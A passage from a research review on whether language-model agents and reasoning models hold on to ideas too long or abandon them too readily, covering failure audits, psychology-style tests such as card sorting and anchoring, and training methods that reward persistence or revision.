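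Plan-and-Execute runs were labeled with anchoring less often than ReAct runs, and with failure to update more often. Writing a plan may lead an agent to consider more causes at the start and then make it slower to revise them. But the planning runs also broke down far more often in the smallest models, with execution errors in 87% of one model's runs and 77% of another's, so these errors may explain some of the difference.

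Anchoring, repetition and failure to update were among the best predictors of a wrong diagnosis, and each was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in correctness. Differences between models may explain part of this. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, anchored more than most and was among the least accurate, so anchoring could be linked to errors without causing them.

### Reasoning in place of acting

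An earlier version of the complaint about excessive speculation appeared in February 2025, when *The Danger of Overthinking* described three patterns in the agents of the time. In "analysis paralysis", the agent plans at length and does little. In "rogue actions", it issues several actions at once without waiting for the result of the first. In "premature disengagement", it ends the task because of an outcome it has predicted but not checked.

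None of the three patterns is necessarily indecision. A paralysed agent may be elaborating one plan without ever switching to another. An agent that issues several actions at once is assuming that the first will work, which is closer to overcommitment. Premature disengagement can be either overcommitment or indecision. An agent that stops because it is sure its repair works has committed to the repair without testing it, while one that abandons a sound repair because it expects failure has dropped a good hypothesis without evidence. In all three patterns, the agent relies on its own prediction when it could have tested that prediction in the environment.

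The cloud study shows when this does harm. With the ReAct method, Qwen3-4B used its tools to explore the system in only 23% of runs, while other models averaged about 95%. On the harder of the two systems, its three guesses still included the faulty component in 33% of cases, the highest rate of any model. But it traced a valid path from the fault to the alerts in only 8% of cases, compared with 73% for Llama 3.3. The alerts in the prompt were apparently enough to guess the location, but the path depended on connections that only the tools could reveal.

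Speculation had no consistent relation to accuracy. Among ReAct runs, those labeled speculative were about one and a half times as likely to be right as the others, but among planning runs they were less than a quarter as likely. The main difference seems to be execution errors, which occurred in 81% of the speculative planning runs and 0.5% of the speculative ReAct runs. An agent that hesitates may therefore do no worse as long as it eventually finishes.

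### Six changes of mind before one move

An action log shows only the move an agent finally made. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the agent's reasoning before each move. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, has to cross a small grid, collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. It sees the whole grid at every step. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per move and forced it to choose a direction each time.

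Over 1,276 moves, the preferred direction changed 6.0 times on average before the commitment point, which typically came 49% of the way through the trace. When a move also included a written decision, the forced choice had almost always settled before it, typically 523 tokens earlier.

Many of the six changes could be harmless, even if they look like indecision. If the goal lies above and to the right, going up and going right may both begin a shortest route, and a model could alternate between them without making its route longer. The preferred direction was among the best available at 77% of the points tested. The count also depends on how often researchers check the preferred direction. In a subset of 46 moves with more frequent readings, they recorded 682 changes, nearly 15 per move, although those moves may also have been harder.

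This subset offers the best evidence of indecision in an agent. At each reading, the researchers also asked the model six questions about its situation, such as whether it had the key and whether a wall blocked the way left. The model changed direction 682 times, but an answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 161 cases, the model went from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those it did so even though all six answers stayed right. However, the questions covered the model's immediate surroundings, so it may still have miscounted the length of a route.

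Okcu and colleagues also tested how firmly the model held its choice. They took the prompt for one move and attached part of the reasoning from a move in a different position. The model then gave the direction from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original choice for the grid in the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. This happened even when they borrowed just the first tenth of the reasoning. The model followed the text over the grid, much as the vision-language models did in the previous section.

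In a second test, they added one sentence stating that the runner-up direction was correct. The model always switched when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence caused a switch in under 10% of cases. The model had to choose immediately after the insertion, and the effect of the false corrections that Zhou and colleagues inserted mostly wore off when the model could keep reasoning. Still, the commitment point only shows that a preference stayed the same when nothing challenged it, and this result shows that a single sentence can change such a preference.

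In the grid world, the agent may also loop because it has no record of its earlier moves. If it walks into a wall, nothing changes and its next prompt is identical to the last, so it may well repeat the mistake without being overcommitted to an idea. In three cases the researchers examined, the model chose a blocked direction even though it correctly answered that a wall was there.

### Commoner, or easier to see?

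Both audits of hidden-rule tasks present early fixation as a leading cause of failure, but neither was as well placed to detect the opposite problem, in which an agent drops good ideas too readily. *UltraHorizon* names two root causes, locking and gaps in basic ability. An agent that kept dropping good ideas would have to go under the second, alongside poor memory and faulty tool use. Even the cloud study has no label for abandoning a correct hypothesis without reason.

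Overcommitment is also easier to spot in a log than indecision, because anyone can see the same failed command five times in a row. To recognise indecision, an annotator must know which hypothesis the agent held, that it was right or at least promising, and that nothing the agent had seen counted against it. Most of this appears only in the reasoning, if anywhere, and an agent can change its preference six times before making one ordinary move.

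Hindsight adds to the imbalance because Xu and colleagues' 47 runs had all failed. In a task about finding rules, a failed run usually ends with a rule still missing, so its search will look as if it stopped too early, whatever went wrong. Successful runs may contain just as many hasty conclusions that happened to be right.

One scheme did include a label for too much deliberation, and the judge applied it to 22.2% of ReAct runs, almost as many as the 23.8% it labeled as anchoring. This suggests that researchers' choice of categories explains part of the apparent excess of overcommitment. But speculation isn't the same as indecision, so the similar rates don't show that the two failures are equally common. The records are good evidence that agents often stop testing too early, but not that they do so more often than they abandon good ideas.

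The light puzzles could provide a fairer count. Their rules are fixed and deterministic, so after every action a program could list the rules still consistent with the results. Researchers could ask the agent for its current rule at each step, then count how often it keeps a rule that the results have excluded and how often it drops a correct one. They would need to do this for successful runs as well as failed ones.

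## Tests borrowed from human psychology

An annotator reading an agent's logs has to decide what the evidence warranted at each step. Psychologists have long avoided this problem by designing tasks in which the experimenter controls the evidence and knows the best response to it. Anchoring and several related terms come from such experiments, and researchers have recently given some of the same tests to language models.

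### How people hold on to a first idea

Anchoring occurs when an initial number pulls a later estimate toward it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the number it showed, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

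Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence that fits what one already believes. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, Wason (1960) told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and let them test other triples before they announced what they thought it was. The rule was any three increasing numbers. A student who suspected "going up by two" would typically test triples such as 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules, whereas 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake. Only six students got the rule right without first announcing a wrong one.

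*Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Luchins, 1942) studied the Einstellung effect, in which a practised method blocks a better one. People had to measure out 100 units of water with jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is 127 − 21 − 2 × 3. After several problems with the same formula, they were asked to measure 20 units with jars holding 23, 49 and 3. Most used the long formula again, although 23 − 3 is enough. People without the practice usually saw the shorter method. Many of the practised group also failed to solve a further problem where only the short method worked.

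Chess players show the same effect. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tracked the eyes of experts who had found a familiar winning sequence when a shorter one existed. The players reported that they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first idea. People can therefore sincerely believe they are considering other options when they are not, much as a model can keep writing "alternatively" in its reasoning trace and still return to the same answer.

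Doctors call a similar fault premature closure, which means failing to consider reasonable alternatives once a first diagnosis seems to fit. In *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) reviewed 100 cases of diagnostic error and found that premature closure was the most common cognitive cause. They reviewed only cases with errors, so their study has the same hindsight problem as the audits of failed agents.

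These effects only partly overlap with overcommitment. Wason's students often had no contrary evidence to resist, because they hadn't looked for any. Luchins's long formula gave the right amount of water on the 20-unit problem and required only some extra pouring.

### Distraction and overreaction

The best-known test of distraction comes from Eriksen and Eriksen (1974), in *Effects of Noise Letters upon the Identification of a Target Letter*. People moved a lever one way or the other depending on the letter in the centre of a row. They were slower when the neighbouring letters called for the opposite response. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave a version of this test to six open models that answered without written reasoning. The models were almost perfect when the neighbours agreed with the centre, but only 40% to 60% correct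 when they didn't, compared with 93% to 96% for people. Some of the models may simply have had trouble working out which letter was in the centre.

People also overreact to weak evidence. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) described a coin that, when spun, lands on one side 60% of the time, and asked which side that was. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the odds that it favours heads are

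$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{h-t}.$$

Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters, so five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 both give a probability of 88%. People were too confident in the first case and far too cautious in the second. They responded to how lopsided the sample was and gave too little weight to its size.

Massey and Wu (2005) found a related pattern in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. People watched coloured balls being drawn from a mostly red urn, which could be switched at some point for a mostly blue one. They knew the chance of a switch in each round and the mixture in each urn. Suppose the first ball is blue. If a switch has a 2% chance, and one urn is 60% red and the other 60% blue, the probability that the switch has happened is 3%. If a switch has a 20% chance, and one urn is 90% red and the other 90% blue, the probability is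 69%. Someone who answers 30% both times overreacts in the first case and underreacts in the second. People erred in these directions because they focused on the balls and gave too little weight to the system producing them, which Massey and Wu call "system neglect".

System neglect complicates the idea of a single scale. A person's general readiness to change their mind can stay the same and still be too high for one setting and too low for another. This happens when they react in much the same way to settings that call for different reactions.

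Other research does support a scale, with a trade-off between cognitive stability, which protects a goal from distraction, and flexibility, which allows a switch to a new one. In *How Positive Affect Modulates Cognitive Control* (Dreisbach and Goschke, 2004), people responded to items in one colour and ignored those in another, and then the target colour changed. In some cases the distractor now had the old target colour, which slowed anyone still attending to it. In others it had a new colour, which tended to draw attention. Pleasant pictures reduced interference from the old target colour but increased interference from the new colour.

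However, the trade-off between resisting distraction and being ready to switch tasks may not be fixed. In *No Need to Choose*, Geddert and Egner (2022) separately varied how often distractors conflicted with the target and how often the task changed. People adjusted the two independently. If the two are separable in people, researchers need direct evidence from models before concluding that models face a trade-off.

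### Keeping a goal too long

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on a fishing game that Holton, Grohn and colleagues designed for people in 2024. The player fills a net with crabs, octopuses or fish and scores a point for each full net. Each turn brings a new offer of each animal, and switching to another animal empties the net.

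Suppose a net has room for 100 animals and already contains 40 crabs. If each turn offers 10 crabs or 25 fish, filling the net with crabs takes six more turns, while starting over with fish takes only four, so the player should throw the crabs away. People tend to keep them, an example of the sunk-cost fallacy. The researchers measured persistence as the advantage of switching at which a player was equally likely to stay or switch. An ideal player scores 0, and a negative score means switching too soon.

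| Player | Persistence | Nets filled | Best alternative chosen when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't in the table because it abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those 10. The offers appeared in random order, so it wasn't simply picking the first one listed.

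Persistence, which was highest in Claude and lowest in Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, does not fully explain the results. Qwen3 persisted about as much as Gemini but filled five fewer nets, perhaps partly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched, which is more a matter of judgement than of readiness to switch. Centaur often failed to name a valid option and had to try again, so its early switching may reflect erratic answers. Gemini's results may resemble people's because the human data were public and could have been in its training data.

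In the paper's main experiment, players chose which of six potions to make and then guessed the recipe. Claude chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, although only 7% of its recipes worked. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, its success rate rose to 45%, but it still repeated its choice 96% of the time.

Asking for up to 100 words of reasoning had no consistent effect on repetition. Gemini's rate fell from 53% to 30% and Qwen3's from 94% to 69%, while GPT-5's rose from 93% to 98%. GPT-5 was mostly repeating a recipe that worked, so its repetition wasn't overcommitment. But the repetition left GPT-5 badly prepared for a surprise test on all six potions, where it scored 32% even with reasoning, compared with 64% for people.

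### Sorting cards

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s, comes closer to measuring both failures at once. The player matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was right. The experimenter knows which rule applies to each card, and changes the rule without warning after a run of correct matches. A *perseverative error*, which corresponds roughly to overcommitment, is sorting a card by the old rule after it has stopped working. *Failure to maintain set*, which corresponds roughly to indecision, is dropping a rule that still works.

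Studies disagree about whether models match people. The six models tested by De Langis and colleagues got 27% to 44% of cards right, compared with 70% to 80% for people, and did not improve with more practice on a rule. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) found that three models from 2024 did about as well as 30 people. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), several of the five models did at least as well as the 120 people who took the test, and most of them did better. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), the best of ten reasoning models matched or beat 11 people when the cards were presented as text, but models generally did worse with images.

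Written reasoning explains much of the disagreement, as Hao and colleagues showed by testing the same models with and without it. Each session had 64 cards, and the rule changed after ten correct matches in a row.

| Model | Rules completed, answering directly | Rules completed, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 4.6 |

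People completed 4.7. These figures are all for cards described in text. The models did about as well on a version about alien planets with the same structure, so they probably weren't just recalling the famous test. De Langis and colleagues deliberately left out written reasoning because people sort each card in about a second. They argue that a fair comparison should measure automatic responses. Their result therefore provides little evidence about how a model behaves when it can reason at length.

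The wording of the prompt also affects results. Hao and colleagues' prompt said that no rule would combine several features. Without that sentence, Gemini completed 2.6 rules instead of 4.8, while Claude completed 4.7 instead of 5.0. Gemini may have done worse because it searched through more complicated rules, rather than because it became less likely to switch. De Langis and colleagues used 30 versions of each prompt and found that changing the version could reverse which of two models scored higher.

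#### What counts as a perseverative error

Even a perfect player makes one perseverative error at each rule change, because the player can't know that the rule has changed until the old one fails. With written reasoning, Claude completed five rules and made 6.3 perseverative errors on average, so about five of those errors were unavoidable.

Li and colleagues found that most models made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people did the reverse. The models may have persisted with old rules more than people did. But a player who learns each rule quickly makes few other errors, so unavoidable perseverative errors form a larger share of the total.

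A low count of perseverative errors can be just as misleading. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered directly from images, it made only 1.7 perseverative errors, fewer than Claude at its best. But it also made 40 other errors and completed almost no rules, so it had little opportunity to keep using one for too long.

Studies also define perseverative errors differently. Suppose the rule changes from colour to shape, and a player sorts the next five cards by colour, number, number, colour and shape. Hao and colleagues would count two errors, the first and fourth cards, because these follow the old rule. Haznitrama and colleagues would also count two, but the third and fourth cards, because they count any return to a rule that feedback has already excluded since the change.

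When a card matches another on two features, the match doesn't reveal which rule the player followed. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which compares Centaur with 375 students, uses cards that share at most one feature with any of the four options. With these cards, a random choice would follow any given rule 25% of the time. The models in de Langis and colleagues' study followed the previous rule on 31% to 50% of cards, so some of their perseverative errors could be guesses.

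#### Both errors can rise together

Perseverative errors and failures to maintain set can increase together, which should not happen if a single scale governed both. With written reasoning, GPT-4o made 7.6 perseverative errors on both text and images, but its failures to maintain set rose from 0.1 per session on text to 1.1 on images. Haznitrama and colleagues found that adding background colour as a fourth feature increased both kinds of error among the weaker models they tested on images. These models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule.

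This fits the suggestion in the section on images that poor perception can lead to both failures. It doesn't rule out a trade-off between them, though, because a harder task could increase both even if greater readiness to switch still reduced one and increased the other. A better test would change a model's readiness to switch while keeping its ability the same.

### When a tool stops working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, replaced the cards with software tools. An agent arranges meetings using three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which works at any time. Each session lasts 90 turns, and the working group can change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65. After turns 40 and 65, Ye copied the session and continued it in three ways, one of them with no change, to separate the effect of a change from the agent's usual habits.

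The first three columns cover the period after the second change, when the only group that worked was one that had never worked before. The last two give an overall score for all the sessions, with and without an added instruction.

| Model | Share of calls to the working group | Turns without a call to it | Tasks completed | Overall score | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 13% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
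| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40% | 34% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 17% | 39% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 23% | 57% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks yet had one of the lowest overall scores. The score is the product of the shares of calls that go to the working group after each change. An agent that always calls the working group and one other gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after two changes, even if it completes every task. GPT-5.5 usually called the working group along with others, a pattern Ye calls "retention". It did so even when nothing had changed, so the extra calls were more a habit than a response to failure. They may also be sensible when a call uses few resources and any tool might fail.

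The opposite pattern, "concentration", means using one group and missing the one that works after a change. DeepSeek did this in some sessions, often staying with a group it had chosen early. Ye counts a return to the old group as perseveration only if the agent had first settled on that group, since otherwise it may still be exploring.

The added instruction told agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to change groups after a failure. It greatly improved the two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, and barely helped the others. MiMo missed the working group even more often when that group was new. The instruction bases the choice to stay or switch on the latest result, without favouring either. The improvement in GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek suggests that they could follow a good rule for switching but didn't use one by default.

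The tool descriptions also changed behaviour. In a separate test with five groups of tools, GPT-5.5 used all five groups on a typical turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, and about one when they presented them as rival providers. An observer who saw only the tool calls might mistake a reasonable reading of the instructions for indecision.

### More reasoning, much the same bias

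If written reasoning works like careful human thought, more of it might be expected to reduce bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on seven models with 30 workplace decisions covering six biases. Each decision had a neutral version and one with a biasing detail, such as an irrelevant number. The models chose from a scale of *n* options, and the bias score is

$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}.$$

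Here $\mu_C$ is the average choice in the neutral version and $\mu_T$ is the average choice in the version with the biasing detail. The factor *k* is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction usually seen in humans.

| Bias | Average score |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 |
| Availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) | −0.035 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 |
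| Confirmation bias | −0.139 |
| Framing (reacting to gains or losses in the wording) | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 |

Only anchoring showed a bias in the same direction as in humans. Its score corresponds to a shift of about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale. Escalation of commitment, or investing more in a failing course of action, is the bias closest to overcommitment. All seven models showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction from humans on this test. However, with five decisions for each bias, only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable.

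Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. Their bias was larger by 0.031 on average, a difference well within the range of chance. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias in any model.

The models reasoned much less than the token limits allowed. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens and recorded how many each model used. At the highest limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 tokens and GPT-5.1 only 118. GPT-5.1 used almost the same amount at every limit above zero, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest of those limits. The study is therefore good evidence that a few hundred tokens of reasoning don't remove these biases, but it provides little evidence about traces of 10,000 tokens or more.

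Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions. The average reduction was 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and could still be due to chance.

### Similar errors, different causes

A model and a person can make the same mistake for different reasons. Psychologists often explain human errors by limited memory, the effort of thinking, or a motive such as the wish to have been right. None of these explanations applies directly to a model that can still read all of its earlier text.

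People often tried recipes in the order the ingredients appeared on the screen, so they only had to remember the last recipe they had tried. They did this 13 times on average, while every model averaged fewer than four. As a rough test of the memory explanation, Molinaro and colleagues let the models see only the last 12 to 120 of the game's 188 turns. Most models got worse at the recipes, but their choices of potion hardly changed, and they searched in order even less. The researchers acknowledge that deleting old turns is a crude imitation of human forgetting.

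The effort explanation is harder to test. More reasoning did not reduce anchoring in Kraishan's models, but paying Tversky and Kahneman's participants for accuracy did not reduce theirs either. These similar results don't establish whether the cause is the same.

The classic experiment on motive is *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which business students put more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. A model might also stay with its own choice, but only because that choice is part of its input. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this by hiding a model's first answer from it, which is impossible to do with people.

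The main model tested, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and answered again. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With its first answer visible and no advice, it never changed. Seeing its first answer clearly made the model more likely to repeat it, although some of the changes when the answer was hidden are just inconsistency, because the model may choose differently the second time by chance.

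The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. If a model is 70% confident and an adviser known to be right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 50%. The models' confidence tended to fall further. Kumaran and colleagues therefore attribute stubbornness to a pull towards the model's own visible answer and excessive doubt to a separate oversensitivity to contradiction, and both can operate in the same exchange.

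Researchers could also test the analogy with people by presenting a wrong idea as either the model's own or a colleague's, while keeping its wording, position and plausibility the same. If something like self-justification is at work, the model should defend the idea more strongly when it is presented as the model's own. If the text alone is responsible, changing the label should make little difference.

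If stability trades off against flexibility, telling a model to hold on to rules should make it commit more perseverative errors and fewer failures to maintain set. Both increased in the nearest existing test, in which Hao and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act like someone with impaired goal maintenance. Perseverative errors rose from 6.3 to 12.5 and failures to maintain set from 0 to 0.6. But this was role-play, so the results may reflect only how the model represents such a person.

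Massey and Wu's urn task would provide a sharper test. Researchers could give a reasoning model four versions of it, combining a low or high chance of a switch with weak or strong evidence, and compare the model's answers with the correct probabilities. A model that was generally too slow to revise its answers would underreact in all four versions, and one that was too quick would overreact in all four. A model with system neglect would overreact when switches were rare and the evidence weak, and underreact when switches were common and the evidence strong. Making that model quicker or slower to revise its answers in general would reduce one error but increase the other.

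## Training trials: does each failure need its own remedy?

Restarting a trace before its first mistake, or sending a model back to an abandoned idea as SmartSwitch does, repairs one trace at a time. Training changes what a model does by default, so the wrong remedy could do lasting harm. If a developer rewards a model for staying with its ideas, the model should abandon fewer good ones but may also keep more bad ones. Rewarding revision may have the opposite effect. This argument implies that each failure needs its own remedy, and that developers have to find out which failure a model has before they train it.

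The rival argument is that both failures come from one missing skill, judging whether the current line of reasoning is likely to work. Suppose a model pauses partway through its first idea. Half of such ideas are good and lead to the right answer 70% of the time if the model continues, and the other half do so only 10% of the time. A fresh idea works 40% of the time. The model gets 40% right whether it always continues, always switches or chooses at random, so making it more or less persistent only exchanges one failure for the other. But if it judges correctly four times out of five whether its idea is good, and switches when it thinks the idea is bad, it gets 49% right. With perfect judgement it gets 55%.

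If 80% of first ideas are good instead, the coin-tossing model gets 49% right and the model that always continues gets 58%, although its judgement is no better. So when accuracy rises after training, the model may have learned to judge its ideas or only to keep them. Researchers have to measure both overcommitment and indecision to find out which.

### Training a model to stay with an idea

*SteadyThought* uses preference training, which shows a model pairs of outputs and makes it more likely to produce the preferred one. The researchers had each model attempt 1,051 olympiad-level mathematics problems and split every response at its blank lines. They marked a break as a switch if the next piece opened with one of nine phrases, such as "alternatively" or "another approach", or if the entropy of the model's predictions was high on both sides of the break. The entropy test catches changes that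 don't begin with one of those phrases, as when a model stuck on a geometric argument wrote "Let me think about the coordinates". For each model they chose the lowest entropy threshold at which at least 80% of the marked breaks were real changes of direction.

They then tested each thought (the text between two switches). They gave the model the question and that thought, without the earlier ones, and made it continue to a final answer while keeping the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "however" close to zero. If the answer was right, they used this continuation as the preferred output and everything the model had originally written after that thought as the rejected output. Between 12% and 14% of the thoughts yielded a usable pair, or about 1,800 to 2,100 pairs per model.

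The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid Q, T_i) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid Q, T_i) - \gamma\right),$$

averaged over all pairs. Here *Q* is the question, $T_i$ the thought, $y_w$ the preferred continuation, $y_l$ the rejected one, π the model's probability and σ the logistic function. Dividing by the lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ matters because the preferred text is usually much shorter. For the smallest model, β was 2 and the margin γ was 1. If the preferred text has an average log-probability of −0.4 per token and the rejected text −0.5, the loss is 1.17. It falls to 0.69 once the gap between them reaches 0.5.

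The table gives averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, a test of school arithmetic and a test of programming.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 (1.5B) | 55.4% | 57.3% | 6,682 | 4,680 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2% | 84.2% | 6,122 | 4,011 |
| Distilled R1 (14B) | 79.7% | 82.0% | 5,001 | 4,036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.9% | 87.8% | 5,681 | 4,520 |

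The reductions in token use are large and consistent. Although the training problems were all in English, Qwen3-8B's answers to a Chinese mathematics test also became 58% shorter and slightly more accurate. The models therefore learned more than just to avoid certain English words.

The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. Most of Qwen3-8B's gain came from programming, where its score rose from 71.8% to 83.2%. The decoding penalty on switch words raised the same score to 81.1% while barely shortening the answers, so little of that gain seems specific to the training. All the tests also stopped traces at 14,336 tokens, and Qwen3-8B's traces averaged about 10,900 tokens on AIME before training. Shorter traces reach that limit less often, which could raise accuracy even if the model reasons no better.

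The paper's own example shows the difficulty. Before training, Qwen3-8B apparently found the right values in its first thought, spent ten more thoughts checking them, and hit the limit without answering. After training, it answered correctly in 7,413 tokens. The original trace shows needless rechecking more than indecision, because the model never settled on another answer.

#### Was lock-in measured?

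The training data in *SteadyThought* could easily produce overcommitment. In every preferred example, staying with the idea was right, so a model that learned always to continue would fit all of them. The rejected text may also end in the right answer, since only the forced continuation has to pass a check. The list of suppressed words includes "check", "verify" and "maybe", so the preferred examples contain very little open doubt.

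As one test of whether learning to persist makes a model less able to recover from mistakes, the researchers collected responses in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified the first thought as wrong, and had the models continue from that thought. After training, the recovery rate rose from 13.2% to 20.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 23.5% to 26.6% for Qwen3-8B. This counts against the idea that learning to persist must make recovery less likely.

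The test is fairly gentle, though, because each wrong thought ended where the original model had changed direction, which gave the trained model a natural point to leave it. The paper doesn't give the number of cases. The untrained models wrote 7,800 to 9,800 more tokens on average, which suggests that many ran into the limit. The test also counts only right answers, so it doesn't show how often a model that failed kept the wrong idea and how often it moved on to another wrong one.

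Comparisons with simpler methods better support the claim that selection matters. Suppressing "wait" and similar words throughout every trace cut the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 60.4% to 49.2%, whereas *SteadyThought* raised it to 64.6%. Training the smallest model on only the preferred continuations cut its accuracy from 27.5% to 20.8%, but including rejected ones for comparison raised it to 30.8%.

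### Giving each stretch of a trace its own credit

With its uniform credit, ordinary reinforcement learning treats a trace that finds the right answer and then loses it as a plain failure. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, divide the trace wherever the model states an answer and compare each stated answer with the correct one. In their method, DASH, the credit for a token at position *t* is

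$$a_t = \begin{cases} +|A|\,d & \text{if its stretch ends in a right answer} \\ -|A|\,w(t) & \text{if its stretch ends in a wrong answer,} \end{cases}$$

where $|A|$ is the size of the credit or blame that the whole trace would have received. The factor *d* starts at 1 and shrinks each time the model only confirms a right answer it already has. The factor *w* grows from 1 to 3 over the stretch, so blame increases the longer the model continues towards a wrong answer.

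If the right answer is 220 and a trace states 198, 220, 220 and 198 in turn, ordinary reinforcement learning would discourage the whole trace. DASH gives full credit for the correction to 220, gives less for the repeat, and penalizes the return to 198. It also gives a little credit to the text before the first stated answer, because the trace was right at some point.

This rule rewards the result of staying or switching rather than either choice itself, which is close to what the one-skill argument recommends. But if a trace never states a right answer, the rule gives neither credit nor blame to the text before the first stated answer. When a model pursues one wrong idea from the start and states its answer only at the end, all of its reasoning comes before that answer. DASH therefore does not discourage the plainest kind of overcommitment, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would have.

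The gains were small on the main test model, which has 4 billion parameters. Adding DASH to the standard method raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 57.0% to 57.5%. Adding it to a variant that corrects a length-related bias raised the average from 58.1% to 59.5%. In the second comparison, the traces stayed the same length, while phrases that signal abandoning an approach fell by 41%, from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace. Phrases such as "can't be right" rose by 13%, which Lee and colleagues interpret as productive self-checking. On AIME 2025, however, these phrases became more common while accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5%, although Lee and colleagues claim the best result on that test in their conclusion.

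The researchers also tried rewarding short correct answers. The model trained this way scored 58.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 61.8% for the standard method. They attribute the drop to the model being worse at correcting wrong intermediate answers, which one would expect if pushing it to finish sooner also made it slower to reconsider.

### Training a model to keep looking

In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "persistence" in nearly the opposite sense. They train vision-language models to keep searching after a failed attempt, which often means giving up the current answer. The questions are about small details in large images, such as a number on a shipping container, and the model can zoom in up to ten times. Looking again can therefore provide new evidence, which it could not do for most of the models in the section on images.

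GPT-6.1 classed about 75% of the errors by Qwen3-VL-8B, the main model, as giving up or answering too soon. Ordinary reinforcement learning did little about this. Accuracy on the hardest questions was 53.8% after ten training steps and 50.0% after 200. The reason may be that training compares each attempt with the average for the same question. If all eight attempts fail, they get the same accuracy reward, and the model learns nothing from it. Early in training this happened with 38% of the questions.

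The new method keeps the accuracy reward unchanged but alters the attempts. When the model gives a wrong answer, the software deletes that answer and the reasoning just before it but keeps all the earlier zooms. It then inserts a passage beginning "Let's see. I still don't have decisive evidence" and forces another zoom. This repeats until the model is right or its budget runs out. After a failed first attempt, the model eventually succeeded between 18% and 29% of the time, and the share of questions on which every attempt failed dropped from 38% to 23%.

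Accuracy carries most of the weight in the reward, and smaller terms cover format, extra zooms and repeated views. If *u* is the number of zooms after the first, a correct attempt loses

$$\frac{(1+10u)^{0.15}-1}{1.5}$$

before weighting. The second zoom costs 0.29, but all nine extra zooms together cost only 0.64, so long searches remain worthwhile if they succeed. The method also penalises each deleted wrong answer separately. Finally, the model learns to predict whether an answer should be accepted or retried, from a balanced set of right and wrong answers. At test time, when nobody supplies the correct answer, this prediction decides whether to force another zoom.

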